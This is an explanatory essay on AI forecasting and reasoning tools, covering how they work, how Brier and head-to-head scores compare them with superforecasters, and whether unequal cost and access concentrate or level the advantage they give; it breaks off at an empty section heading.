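# Who gains from AI reasoning and forecasting tools when cost and access are unequal

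## What the tools are and the four ways access can be unequal

AI reasoning and forecasting tools, or epistemic tools for short, are programs that research a question, weigh what they find and give an answer, often as a probability. A user might ask whether the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates by next July, how much a road charge would reduce city traffic, or whether a claim in a news story is true. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* classes these tools as "AI for epistemics", meaning AI that helps people work out what is true. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies might handle the arrival of advanced AI.

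In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) estimated that a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, and reported that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat them on standard questions. The AI forecasters cost dollars and take minutes. But the strongest usually run on proprietary models, some have a waiting list, and all work better for users who know how to ask. A fall in the price of good judgment could therefore still leave AI companies and governments further ahead of the regulators, charities and journalists who watch them. Forethought expects unequal access to the best AI systems and to computing power, and thinks this will help anyone who wants to distort what other people believe.

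### One forecast from start to finish

In July 2026 Alexander tried a forecasting system from FutureSearch, a small company, and described the result in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander wanted to know its chances. "Success" is too vague to forecast, so the question became how likely the US rate of such infections was to halve by 2040.

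Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (separate runs of the AI, each with a smaller job), read 16 websites and begun checking whether an air-cleaning standard could spread to ordinary homes. After five minutes it returned an answer of 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost to Alexander of $8. It explained that several conditions all had to be met. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine research have failed against them. The project's roadmap put products at least five to seven years away, which left little time for trials and approval. People might not bother to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. The US does not routinely count colds, so even a real halving would be hard to confirm.

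A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the wording. The agreement is reassuring, but all three worked from much the same public evidence and could share a mistake. The 212 sources don't prove much by themselves either. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a common failing of forecasting agents: they collect a great deal, summarise it in prose and then attach a probability with no explicit link to the evidence. The paper proposes making the agent state a starting probability and how much each further fact moves the odds, so that a reader can check each step. For example, a starting probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a fact that halves the odds makes them 1 to 18, or about 5%.

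A system like FutureSearch's is built on a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generating content. Most models learn to do this from data. Forecasting companies usually start from a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, and build a scaffold around it. The scaffold is software that makes the model search, split a question, forecast several times and combine the answers.

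Some parts of a scaffold are just written instructions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), a FutureSearch paper, reprints instructions telling the model that it is a professional forecaster on a team and should start by writing one to five subquestions, each with background and a rule for settling the answer. Other agents then forecast the subquestions without knowing the main question, and their answers are used in the final forecast. For the colds question, one subquestion might be whether a broad cold vaccine will win approval by 2035.

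Bridgewater, an investment firm, has published a fuller account of its own system in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). Several agents research the same question separately, each choosing its next search based on what the last one found. A single run may miss a key article, rely on the wrong base rate (how often events of that kind happen), or give an odd forecast, and averaging the runs removes much of this noise. When the team instead asked a model to read all the forecasts and settle on a number, it did worse than the average because it gave outliers too much weight. The team had more success with a supervisor agent that looks for points of disagreement and runs extra searches to resolve them. Models also tend to give forecasts too close to 50%, so that an event with a true chance of 85% may get 60%. The last step corrects this with a formula known as Platt scaling,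 which moves the probabilities away from 50%. Combining runs is now normal practice. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, 86% of the winners of a fall 2025 tournament for forecasting bots did it.

Engineers call running a trained model "inference." Every question and every extra run adds to the inference cost, whereas the developer pays for training beforehand. Alexander's $8 was a retail price, which has to cover inference and the company's other expenses.

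### How to score a forecast

When 2040 arrives, nobody will be able to tell from the outcome alone whether the 7% forecast was right, since things with a 7% chance sometimes happen. Forecasters instead use scores calculated over many questions. A standard one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

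Suppose someone gives an event a probability of 0.8 and it happens. The gap is 0.2, and 0.2 squared is 0.04. Had the event not happened, the gap would have been 0.8 and the score 0.64. A person who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Some researchers add up the squared gaps for both the "yes" and the "no", which doubles every figure, so it pays to check which version a paper uses.)

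The score also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose ten events each have a true chance of 80%, and eight of them happen. Saying 0.8 every time is the best possible forecast, yet it averages 0.16. Easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise, would bring anybody close to zero. A Brier score is therefore useful only when compared with another forecaster's score on the same questions, and the comparison needs a lot of questions. If colds do not halve, FutureSearch's 7% will score 0.0049 and Preseen's 8.8% will score 0.0077, a difference that luck could easily produce.

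Even specialists find forecasting scores hard to interpret, a problem that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* addresses. The institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasters in which lower scores are better. In spring 2026, superforecasters scored 0.086 and the best AI systems scored 0.103. AI systems have since closed that gap of 0.017, but few readers could say whether it was large.

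Superforecasters are a product of this kind of scoring. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded five university groups to predict hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea or movements in the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, by members of the winning group, reports that the Brier score decided the winner. That group, the Good Judgment Project, took volunteers from all over the world. Each year it put its top performers together in elite teams, a method described in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. They stayed accurate two years running, whereas people who had reached the top by luck would be expected to slide back towards the average the next year. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021),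 a paper from the company that now sells their forecasts, reports that they routinely placed in the top 2%.

Brier scores also show how much a scaffold adds to a model. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested AI agents on 1,417 questions about past events. The agents could search only a frozen library of 15 million documents, so they could not look up the outcomes. The team's own system beat every individual frontier agent by at least 0.011 in Brier score. This result calls for some caution because the team works for FutureSearch, which wrote the test and sells forecasts, but the test can detect differences as small as 0.004. Epoch AI's *BTF-3*, a public chart of results on a later version of the test, lists the same model separately when it runs under different scaffolds. Two organisations can therefore pay for the same model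 and get forecasts of different quality if they use different scaffolds.

### Money, permission, information and skill

Almost any organisation can afford to ask FutureSearch's tool one question, but the price adds up for a watchdog that wants to follow 200 draft laws every week. The tool's manual, *Forecast*, gives a price of $2 to $5 per question at the high-effort setting, and the company charges for each question separately. One pass over the 200 laws therefore costs $400 to $1,000, and a year of weekly passes costs $20,800 to $52,000. A bank could easily pay that, but a charity with three employees would have to give something up. The low-effort setting starts at $0.25 a question but is less accurate. Money may matter even more for building tools than for buying answers. Forethought argues that as AI takes over development work, whoever can devote the most compute to it may end up with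 the best tools.

Money does not help when the owner of a tool will not sell access. At the time of Alexander's test, FutureSearch gave any newcomer $20 in free credit, enough for about four questions, but Preseen was in closed beta and offered only a waiting list. Money also cannot buy access to a model that an AI company keeps for internal use. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and run them without asking. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Users of an open model therefore never need the developer's permission again, although they still need computers to run it on.

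Private information makes a difference even when two people use the same tool. In an example from FutureSearch's manual, a business wants to forecast its subscriber numbers. Given no background, the system forecast between 660 and 22,000 subscribers if the business held its price. Adding two sentences with the current number of subscribers, monthly cancellations and monthly sign-ups narrowed the range to between 1,900 and 2,480. The owner can supply those figures, but an outside consumer group cannot. The narrower range may not be correct, and the manual does not record what happened next. Private information can also matter less than the people who hold it think. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the project's volunteers beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts, who had access to classified material, by 25 to 30%.

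Users also need to ask the question properly and understand the reply. In another example from the manual, the system forecasts that a $9 charge in Chicago would cut traffic into the centre by 12.5% and a $15 charge would cut it by 17.8%. Two city governments could buy that forecast for the same few dollars and use it differently. In one, an analyst might put both prices and the option of no charge into a single request, because FutureSearch warns that options forecast separately are not on a common scale, and tell the council that the likely range for the $9 charge is about 6% to 20%. In the other, an overworked official might ask about each price on a different day and report the two middle figures as facts. Ambiguous wording is a problem for experts too. The superforecaster answered the question on colds with a range because "halving" could refer to the number of colds or to the number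 of people who catch one. Users also need some knowledge to recognise which questions get less reliable answers. Alexander reports that about a year ago AI systems did markedly worse on conditional questions ("if we do this, what follows?"), the kind officials most want answered, and that nobody yet has a good measure of how much the systems have improved.

### Cautious actors, racing actors and the gap between them

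A cautious actor tries to slow, check or make safe a risky development, while a racing actor tries to reach a capability before its rivals. Either kind can be large or small. A wealthy AI lab that delays a model on safety grounds is being cautious for as long as the delay lasts, and it has better tools than almost anyone. A ten-person start-up that hopes to be first to sell an AI system for breaking into computers is racing. A government can do both at once by running a safety regulator and a weapons programme. Small organisations are not always badly equipped. FutureSearch, for example, has a team of eleven researchers and engineers.

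The distinction changes how to read the evidence, because some careful actors will get the best tools even if those tools go to the rich, and a start-up racing its competitors will get them as well as a watchdog if they become cheap.

An organisation's judgment can also improve while it falls further behind others. For example, a regulator's forecasts about an industry might average a Brier score of 0.20 (lower is better), and those of the industry's largest company 0.15. Suppose both buy better tools, and the regulator improves to 0.12 and the company to 0.05. The regulator's forecasts are now much more accurate, but the gap between the two has grown from 0.05 to 0.07.

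Whether the regulator should be pleased depends on what the forecasts are for. A health department ordering flu vaccine needs only an accurate forecast, because other people's forecasts don't change how many people fall ill. A trader needs to forecast better than other traders. Alexander met the founder of a company whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The founder did not expect to repeat it, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. The AI's returns could therefore fall even if its forecasts stayed just as accurate.

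Forethought calls the danger in such gaps "epistemic power concentration", in which whoever has the best tools could turn better information into money or political influence and use that to stay ahead. It ranks this below the risk that powerful tools will mislead people in ways nobody detects, and the risk that the public will come to rely on a bad tool and find it hard to stop using it.

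## Three views of who gains

Writers disagree about who will gain from AI reasoning tools when access is unequal. Some expect the advantage to concentrate, because those who can spend the most get the best tools and use their winnings to buy better ones. Others expect a levelling, because a tool that costs a few dollars does most for organisations that previously had nothing. A third group thinks both sides focus too much on the tools, since what an organisation can do with knowledge depends on its staff, its legal powers and whether anyone believes it. This section calls these the concentration, levelling and institutions views.

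Few people hold only one of these views. Forethought has published arguments for all three, sometimes in the same article. Scott Alexander is hopeful about cheap forecasts but pessimistic about whether anyone will listen to them.

### Concentration: the biggest spenders build the best tools

Forethought argues that the main limit on these tools changes over time. Two years ago it was mainly the quality of the models. Today's models are good enough for many useful tools that nobody has built yet, so the limit is how much effort people put into building them. Forethought expects the limit to change again as AI systems take over research and software development. An organisation with a large computing budget could then use AI systems to design a tool, write the code, run experiments on it and decide what to try next. Clever ideas and skilled staff would matter less than they do now.

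The organisation would have to pay for the computing needed to run the AI systems that do the researchers' work, carry out the experiments, and perhaps train a specialised model. One experiment might involve testing fifty versions of a forecasting tool's scaffold on a thousand past questions each. At a dollar per forecast, that would cost $50,000, which a bank could easily afford but a charity with three employees could not.

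Forecasting tools would probably be among the first to improve in this way. Events settle whether a forecast was right, so an automated developer can tell which version works better without asking a human. Forethought thinks coding agents are so good partly because their work can be tested in a similar way. Other tools have no such test. It is hard to know, for instance, whether an explanation of a difficult concept has clarified anything or only feels satisfying. If developers need people to judge such things, the judging will take up a growing share of the budget as AI does the rest. A large computing budget therefore helps most with tools whose answers are easiest to check.

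Forethought covers the step from better tools to lasting power in a single sentence. For a large company whose industry faces new rules, the steps might run like this:

1. The company spends more on computing than its regulator or its rivals can, and gets a more accurate forecasting tool.
2. The tool shows it sooner than others which draft rules will pass, which competitor is in trouble, or where a price is heading.
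3. It trades, lobbies and invests on that information, and comes out ahead more often than it otherwise would.
4. The profits and the friendlier rules leave it with more money and more influence.
5. It spends some of the money on the next tool and starts again from a better position.

None of this requires the company to lie or break the law. Whether its lead keeps growing depends on how much of the lead carries over from each round to the next. If a lead of 10 this year leads to 12 next year, it will grow to about 17 after three years. If it leads to only 8, it will shrink to about 5, and rivals will be catching up even though the company still profits from its tool. Forethought doesn't estimate which case is more realistic. Less of the lead carries over when rivals copy the tool or when there is little left to win, as the founder who made $2 million on Kalshi found once the easy profits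 had gone.

Advantages in reasoning may also compound. In an essay on how AI could help or harm people's grasp of the truth, Forethought points out that the better people's tools and information are, the more easily they can see how to improve them. A downward spiral in people's reasoning used to be slower because keeping a population misinformed took many willing helpers, and institutions had time to adapt to new kinds of deception. AI could do the helpers' work and advance too fast for institutions to adapt. In the essay's bleak scenario, companies and nations with a lot of computing power easily distract the public from inconvenient facts and outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold them to account.

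In that scenario, the powerful might not stay well informed either. Their AI systems learn from the same polluted public record as everyone else's, so their judgment would also get worse. Forethought adds that the powerful might instead keep accurate tools for themselves and leave everyone else confused, and says it does not know which is more likely.

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden expects AI companies and governments to be well ahead in building epistemic tools when AI first becomes able to do almost all economically useful work, because they will have the newest models and the methods behind them. Outside projects could become uncompetitive. This is one reason Finnveden recommends starting forecasting teams inside AI companies, or at least consulting the companies closely enough that they would continue the work themselves.

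The outsiders may not be able to rely on skill for long. Finnveden appeals to the "bitter lesson", the idea in AI research that methods using more computing power end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. A small team could spend a year writing instructions for a scaffold and then find that the next model does just as well without them. Alexander expects something similar to happen to the forecasting start-ups, because he thinks the big AI companies can easily copy what gives the start-ups their lead. Their customers might not mind, because anyone with an ordinary chatbot would gain along with the AI companies if ChatGPT and Claude absorbed the start-ups' methods.

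Finnveden wants AI companies to have good tools. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of an AI catastrophe comes from mistakes by powerful people who do not want one and underestimate the danger, so giving them excellent advice would make everyone safer. But it would be a problem if only one group had that advice. If the tools become powerful enough, Finnveden thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that each can check the others. Finnveden also acknowledges that the companies might waste their head start by using their models almost entirely for technical research.

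Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, calls a society that runs on this kind of advantage a "tokenocracy". AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that Frazier said at a September panel that only people with tokens and GPUs, the chips that run the models, can do the research needed to hold AI companies accountable. The example was an investigation of OpenAI whose outside authors were unpaid and used credits from OpenAI.

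People who expect the gains to be concentrated take little comfort from falling prices. In an essay for Tech Policy Press, Frazier criticises a proposal by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to spread the benefits of advanced AI through a "dynamic auction system", which would guarantee nobody a share. Frazier also notes that rural Americans waited decades for electricity, and asks Congress not to make people wait for AI. Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, published by the Brookings Institution, similarly warns that cheaper AI will not by itself close the gap in access.

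*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how the gap could survive. It covers AI agents in general, meaning systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal. FutureSearch's research tool is one. Access to agents can be unequal in availability, quality and quantity, so two organisations that both "have AI" might still be in very different positions.

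Availability is whether an organisation can use even one agent. The seller may not operate in its country, the law may forbid the product, or the organisation may lack the necessary computers. The organisation also needs money, a version in its own language, someone who can operate the agent, and a good scaffold, which only a few providers offer.

Agent quality covers intelligence, speed, reliability, the ability to use other software and databases, and disposition, such as how hard an agent bargains. A gap can close on one of these and stay open on another. A cheap model might let a charity's agent reason as well as a hedge fund's, but the fund's agent could still search commercial shipping and satellite databases that the charity cannot afford. Sharp and colleagues think intelligence and the use of outside tools will matter most for inequality. If they are right, whoever owns the databases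 has a lot of power. Large firms might also benefit from a feedback loop in which private data makes their agents better, better agents attract more customers, and the customers generate more data.

Quantity is the number of agents an organisation can run at once. A watchdog with one agent has to decide which of 200 draft laws to read first, while a company with 200 agents can read them all at the same time. Adding identical agents helps less and less because they increasingly repeat each other's work, and several different cheap agents can sometimes beat one expensive one. But agents can also compete directly, by negotiating, bidding or submitting comments to a public consultation. A citizens' group with a decent agent could find its one submission lost among thousands from a richer opponent. According to Sharp and colleagues, most people will probably get basic agents, while inequality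 persists in the most valuable uses.

### Levelling: good forecasts used to be a luxury

Before AI forecasters, getting an expert forecast took weeks and thousands of dollars. An organisation also had to find a superforecaster, usually through a company, explain the question at length, and persuade everyone else to take the answer seriously. Alexander says that only a few institutions did this, for a few very important questions, and that it made news when they did. One was Google DeepMind, which asked superforecasters about the risks of one of its models. Prediction markets and the forecasting platform Metaculus published forecasts that anyone could consult, but only on a small selection of questions of general interest. A tenants' association wondering about its own city's housing plan had no such source.

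Alexander compares the change to the history of writing. People once had to hire a scribe and bake a clay tablet, and now they press a button. Checking a charity's chances of success, as Alexander did with the colds project, becomes part of reading the news.

Organisations that start with the least have the most to gain from a cheap tool that everyone can buy. Suppose a watchdog has no forecasters and gives every event a 50% chance, for a Brier score of 0.25, while the company it watches has analysts who score 0.15. Both buy the same cheap tool. The watchdog improves to 0.12, and the company's analysts, who improve slightly on the tool's forecasts, reach 0.11. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01 because the company could not buy anything much better than the watchdog could. If a premium tool had been on sale, the company might have pulled further ahead, as in the earlier example of the regulator.

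Sharp and colleagues cite some evidence of this pattern from several studies of firms, in which AI assistance raised the output of less experienced staff. They doubt the effect will last once agents carry out whole jobs with little human help, because the studies were of people using AI as an assistant. But they think agents could help the weaker side in many everyday contests, for example by comparing prices, spotting deceptive offers, or filling in forms to claim benefits people are owed. They think grassroots groups could also use agents to draft policy proposals. They point to ChatGPT's rapid growth in low- and middle-income countries, helped by its plain-language interface. Earlier AI tools required more technical skill and spread much less.

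Small organisations may also find it easier to rely on an AI adviser than on a human one. Software is free to copy, so many organisations can use the same AI system, and a charity that can't judge whether its consultant is honest might trust a system that many others have tested. Finnveden suggests that delegating more of this work to AI could spread the ability to form accurate beliefs more equally, provided that developers learn to train AI systems that reliably seek the truth. Even then, people who leave their judgments to AI have less reason to keep up good habits of reasoning.

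A well-known brand would help too. Alexander's example is Nate Silver, the American election forecaster. People would listen to anyone who could say they had hired Silver, but his time is limited. If an AI forecaster earned a similar reputation, a village council could cite it as easily as a ministry could.

The levelling view can hold even if not everyone has the best system. Sharp and colleagues expect a "good-enough tier" to handle most ordinary work where further improvements bring diminishing returns. In November 2026 Alexander estimated that general chatbots were only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Users who can wait that long, or who don't need the highest accuracy, may never have to pay for a specialised system. Open-weight models go further because users don't have to buy access from a seller. However, Sharp and colleagues warn that computers, engineers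 and expertise then become the scarce resources, and richer organisations have more of all three.

Some tools also work better the more people have them, so nobody gains much by keeping them private. Rose Hadshar (2026), in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, gives three examples. Provenance tracing shows where a claim came from, rhetoric highlighting marks persuasive language that may mislead, and reliability tracking records how often a person or organisation has been right. Being caught in a falsehood would hurt a politician much more if most voters saw a reliability record beside every speech than if only one think tank consulted it. Forethought acknowledges that politicians will adapt by choosing subtler words, but thinks such tools would still do good overall because provenance is hard to fake.

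Hadshar's larger argument is that better public information should make coups and the erosion of democracies harder, because control of information has often played a part in both. If people understood their own interests, a leader would struggle to win a majority for weakening the courts. Judges and legislators, who respond to public opinion, would have more support for resisting. Voters who saw that a better-funded Congress served their interests might persuade Congress to increase its own funding.

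According to Hadshar, many useful tools need only a few users and no new law. A handful of journalists could do a lot with automated open-source intelligence, which draws findings from public material such as satellite images, trade records and company filings. Lawyers and economists could use reliability records to give better advice even if the public never looked at them. Hadshar describes the post as a half-hour note that gives only the favourable case, but mentions in passing that forecasting tools for influential people have "dual use" problems, meaning they could help someone seize power as well as help others resist.

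Forethought warns that responsible organisations could lose an advantage as AI improves, which seems to support the levelling view strongly. Building a good misinformation tracker today takes editorial judgment and knowledge of the subject, and responsible organisations tend to have more of both. As AI does more of the building, computing power will matter more, and Forethought calls it "more symmetrically available". A newsroom's experience would then stop protecting it against a propaganda outfit with the same budget, so some levelling would hurt cautious actors. Forethought also claims that the richest organisations will build the best tools. The two claims are compatible because rich organisations can be careful or careless.

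### Institutions: knowledge needs someone who can act on it

Suppose a pollution regulator buys a forecasting tool and learns that a factory will probably exceed its legal limit next summer. To act on the forecast, the regulator needs an inspector, a law that allows early action, lawyers in case the factory objects, and a minister who will not block the action. A better tool might make the forecast more accurate without providing any of these.

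Forethought accepts much of this. It expects that useful systems will eventually be easy to build, but that getting people to trust the right ones will be hard. People adopt tools they trust, and they come to trust tools that many others use. A mediocre tool that arrives early could therefore keep its place after better ones appear, especially if its maker has a commercial reason to promote it and disparage its rivals. An excellent free tool for charities would change little if donors and courts had never heard of it.

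The general form of the argument comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026). Their paper, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announces a new non-profit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that it will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. In their main example, medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so patients will not get new drugs as fast as laboratories find them.

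They remain interested in AI despite this, and think anyone who finds that trials are the obstacle should next ask how to make trials faster. For watchdogs, that would mean asking why a regulator needs eighteen months to act on a warning, and whether it could safely act in six. This extends the essay's argument, which is not about forecasting tools. It fits their expectation that highly capable models will stay widely available, which would leave organisations differing mainly in how well they can use them.

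Kapoor and colleagues also think AI systems are improving much faster on tasks where success is easy to verify than on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Much of a regulator's work is open-ended, such as deciding whether a company's safety argument is convincing. If the difference persists, the tools will help traders, whose results arrive daily, more than officials who need help with judgment. The institutions view can therefore imply that the private sector gains more, though for reasons unrelated to price.

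Two members of the group, Narayanan and Kapoor, had earlier argued that accuracy would soon reach a limit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought chance causes most of the remaining error and that good human forecasters are already close to the minimum possible error. Alexander, who usually disagrees with them, quotes the passage and admits he has found no decisive refutation. If they are right, extra spending will soon stop improving accuracy, everybody's forecasts will end up about equally good, and organisations will differ mainly in how they use them. Alexander expects the question to be settled within two years.

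People had access to good forecasting methods long before AI, but most professions ignored them. Finnveden guesses that this is because giving probabilities and keeping score is useful, but not useful enough for an outsider who does it to easily beat an experienced professional who does not. Professionals therefore felt little pressure to change, and professional culture changes slowly anyway. Finnveden expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, since developers already measure AI systems by numbers and the growing advantages of using them will be hard to pass up. This is a reply to the institutions view, but the spread Finnveden expects would favor whoever can change habits fastest.

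Alexander is less confident about politics. Governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and adding an AI to the experts who disagree may not change that. Clever people who work in technology regularly post claims online that they could disprove by briefly asking an AI system, sometimes one they are building themselves.

The most telling example is Alexander's response to forecasts about a proposed treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with each side checking the other's data centres. Alexander supports a campaign for the treaty, and the campaign's supporters have put a great deal of money and energy into it. FutureSearch's tool gave the treaty a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander had an "uh oh" moment, then decided that the question was probably outside the range of things that AI forecasters are good at, and kept supporting the campaign. That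 doubt is reasonable, because AI specialists have beaten superforecasters at predicting AI's progress in the past. A 2% chance may also be worth pursuing if the stakes are high enough. But any official who dislikes a forecast can also say that the question is outside the tool's range, and it is hard to show that the official is wrong.

Alexander hopes AI systems might win back some of the public trust that experts lost after some very bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s. That would take years of very good judgements, and in the meantime an organisation with no track record and no legal standing would gain little from its tools.

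On the institutions view, either the rich or the poor could gain, because results depend on how an organisation uses the tools. Sharp and colleagues say that turning an agent's output into results requires fitting it into the way an organisation works, supervising it, knowing the subject, and using it strategically. A small agency with clear legal powers and a few good analysts might get more from a $20 subscription than a large ministry gets from a contract worth millions. A start-up whose founder reads a forecast and changes the plan the same afternoon might do better than both. Knowledge can also fail against power. Hadshar concedes that a strong enough executive could present the public with a done deal that most people oppose.

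### Six questions that would settle it

The disagreement comes down to six factual questions. The table gives the answer to each that would support each view.

| Question | Concentration | Levelling | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does spending more buy more accurate answers? | Yes, far beyond what a small organisation can afford | Only up to a modest sum | Perhaps, but the extra accuracy changes few decisions |
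| Does good reasoning get cheaper for the buyer? | Little, because buyers must keep paying for the newest systems | Yes, enough for a small organisation to use it routinely | Perhaps, but price is not what holds most users back |
| Who may use the strongest models, and when? | Their developers and favoured governments, long before others | Almost everyone, within months | The delay matters little, because organisations take years to make use of a model |
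| How much can outsiders learn from public information? | Little, because companies and states hold the decisive facts | Most of what they need | Often enough already, but they cannot make anyone respond |
| Do staff, skill and authority matter more than tools? | No, because money and computing can replace much of the skill | No, because good tools help people with little skill | Yes |
| When does being slightly behind cost anything? | Often, because the two sides are competing | Seldom, because most users only need a good answer | Less often than being slow to act |

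The concentration view can hold even if some of its assumptions are wrong. The rich could get ahead through spending, privileged access to models or private information, and any one of these would be enough. But the view does require that their advantage lead to real gains. If a slightly better forecast rarely wins a trade, a lawsuit or an election, the loop stops at its third step, however good the company's tool is.

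Levelling requires more conditions to be met at once. A watchdog needs a tool it can afford and is allowed to use, enough public evidence to use it on, and someone who can ask the right question. Cheap tools do not help much if the fact that matters is in a company's private files. But a watchdog that lacks one of these may still be far better off than it was before the tools existed, and that is enough for some purposes.

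If the organisations with the best tools also hire the best analysts and have the most influence over the law, the institutions view predicts the same winners as the concentration view, and the two differ only on the cause. Comparing organisations that have similar tools but very different staff or powers, to see whether they get different results, would help tell the two views apart.

The cost of reaching a fixed standard can fall steeply while the best available system costs as much as ever. People who expect levelling can correctly cite the first fact, and those who expect concentration the second. Which fact matters depends on whether the buyer needs only an accurate forecast, as the health department ordering flu vaccine does, or a better one than its rivals have.

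## Does spending more buy better forecasts?

Spending more can improve forecasts only if there is room for improvement. In two long-running comparisons, one by the forecasting platform Metaculus and one by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Metaculus also asks the people who build AI forecasters how much they spend on them, and their answers are the best public evidence on how spending affects accuracy.

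### How close the best systems are to the best humans

Every four months, Metaculus holds a tournament for AI forecasting programs, called bots. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast 297 questions about the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros, experienced forecasters whom Metaculus pays to serve as a human benchmark, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that no bot was chosen because it had been lucky on the 99 shared ones. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

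The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the Pros', averaged over the questions. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, so where the Pros gave 60% to the outcome that occurred, the bots typically gave about 49%. The bots' score rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and to −0.26 that summer. The summer score is equivalent to the bots giving about 59.8% where the Pros gave 60%.

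Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, meaning that two equally skilled teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. The teams may still differ in skill. The spring result, for example, was compatible with anything from a Pro lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. In the summer, four of the ten Pros outscored every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

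The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison, ForecastBench, uses many more questions but an older human comparison group. Each round has 500 questions, half from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) placed a system from the company Cassi AI at the top of the main leaderboard. Its performance was not statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), and neither was that of submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind.

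The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since, so the institute adjusts each score for how hard the question was. On market questions it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. If the market gave an event 0.7, a forecaster gave it 0.8, and it happened, the adjusted score is 0.04 minus 0.09, or −0.05.

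Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a human score fixed two years ago. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally do better in teams that discuss and revise. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself says its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

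Metaculus's tournament avoids much of this problem because its Pros answer new questions each season and can read and discuss one another's forecasts. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large leads in earlier seasons as evidence for its side, but in September Wilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the lead had almost disappeared. Two comparisons with different weaknesses now give similar answers, so rough parity on this kind of question is fairly believable.

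Good Judgment's other complaint is that AI systems may simply copy prediction markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined this further using 423,396 forecasts from ForecastBench, which gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers to market questions are due. Of the 527 entrants with enough settled questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for a few entrants looking good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

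This test is slightly harsh on the entrants, because ForecastBench compares them with the price on the day their answers are due, which reflects ten more days of news than the price they saw. Against the older price, 69 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard do better, though some of those were probably lucky. Even so, when given the price, ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1 on the benchmark's 100-point index, where always answering 50% earns 50. Copying the price would have earned them about 70.9.

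When traders are already betting on a question, the market's forecast is free and more accurate than those of most AI systems. A good system can still improve the forecast when combined with the market's. Alur and colleagues tested Bridgewater's forecaster on 1,610 questions from busy markets, and its Brier score was 0.126, compared with the market's 0.111 (lower is better). A blend of one-third forecaster and two-thirds market scored 0.106. But many questions, like the tenants' association's about its city's housing plan, have no market.

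### What the bot makers spent

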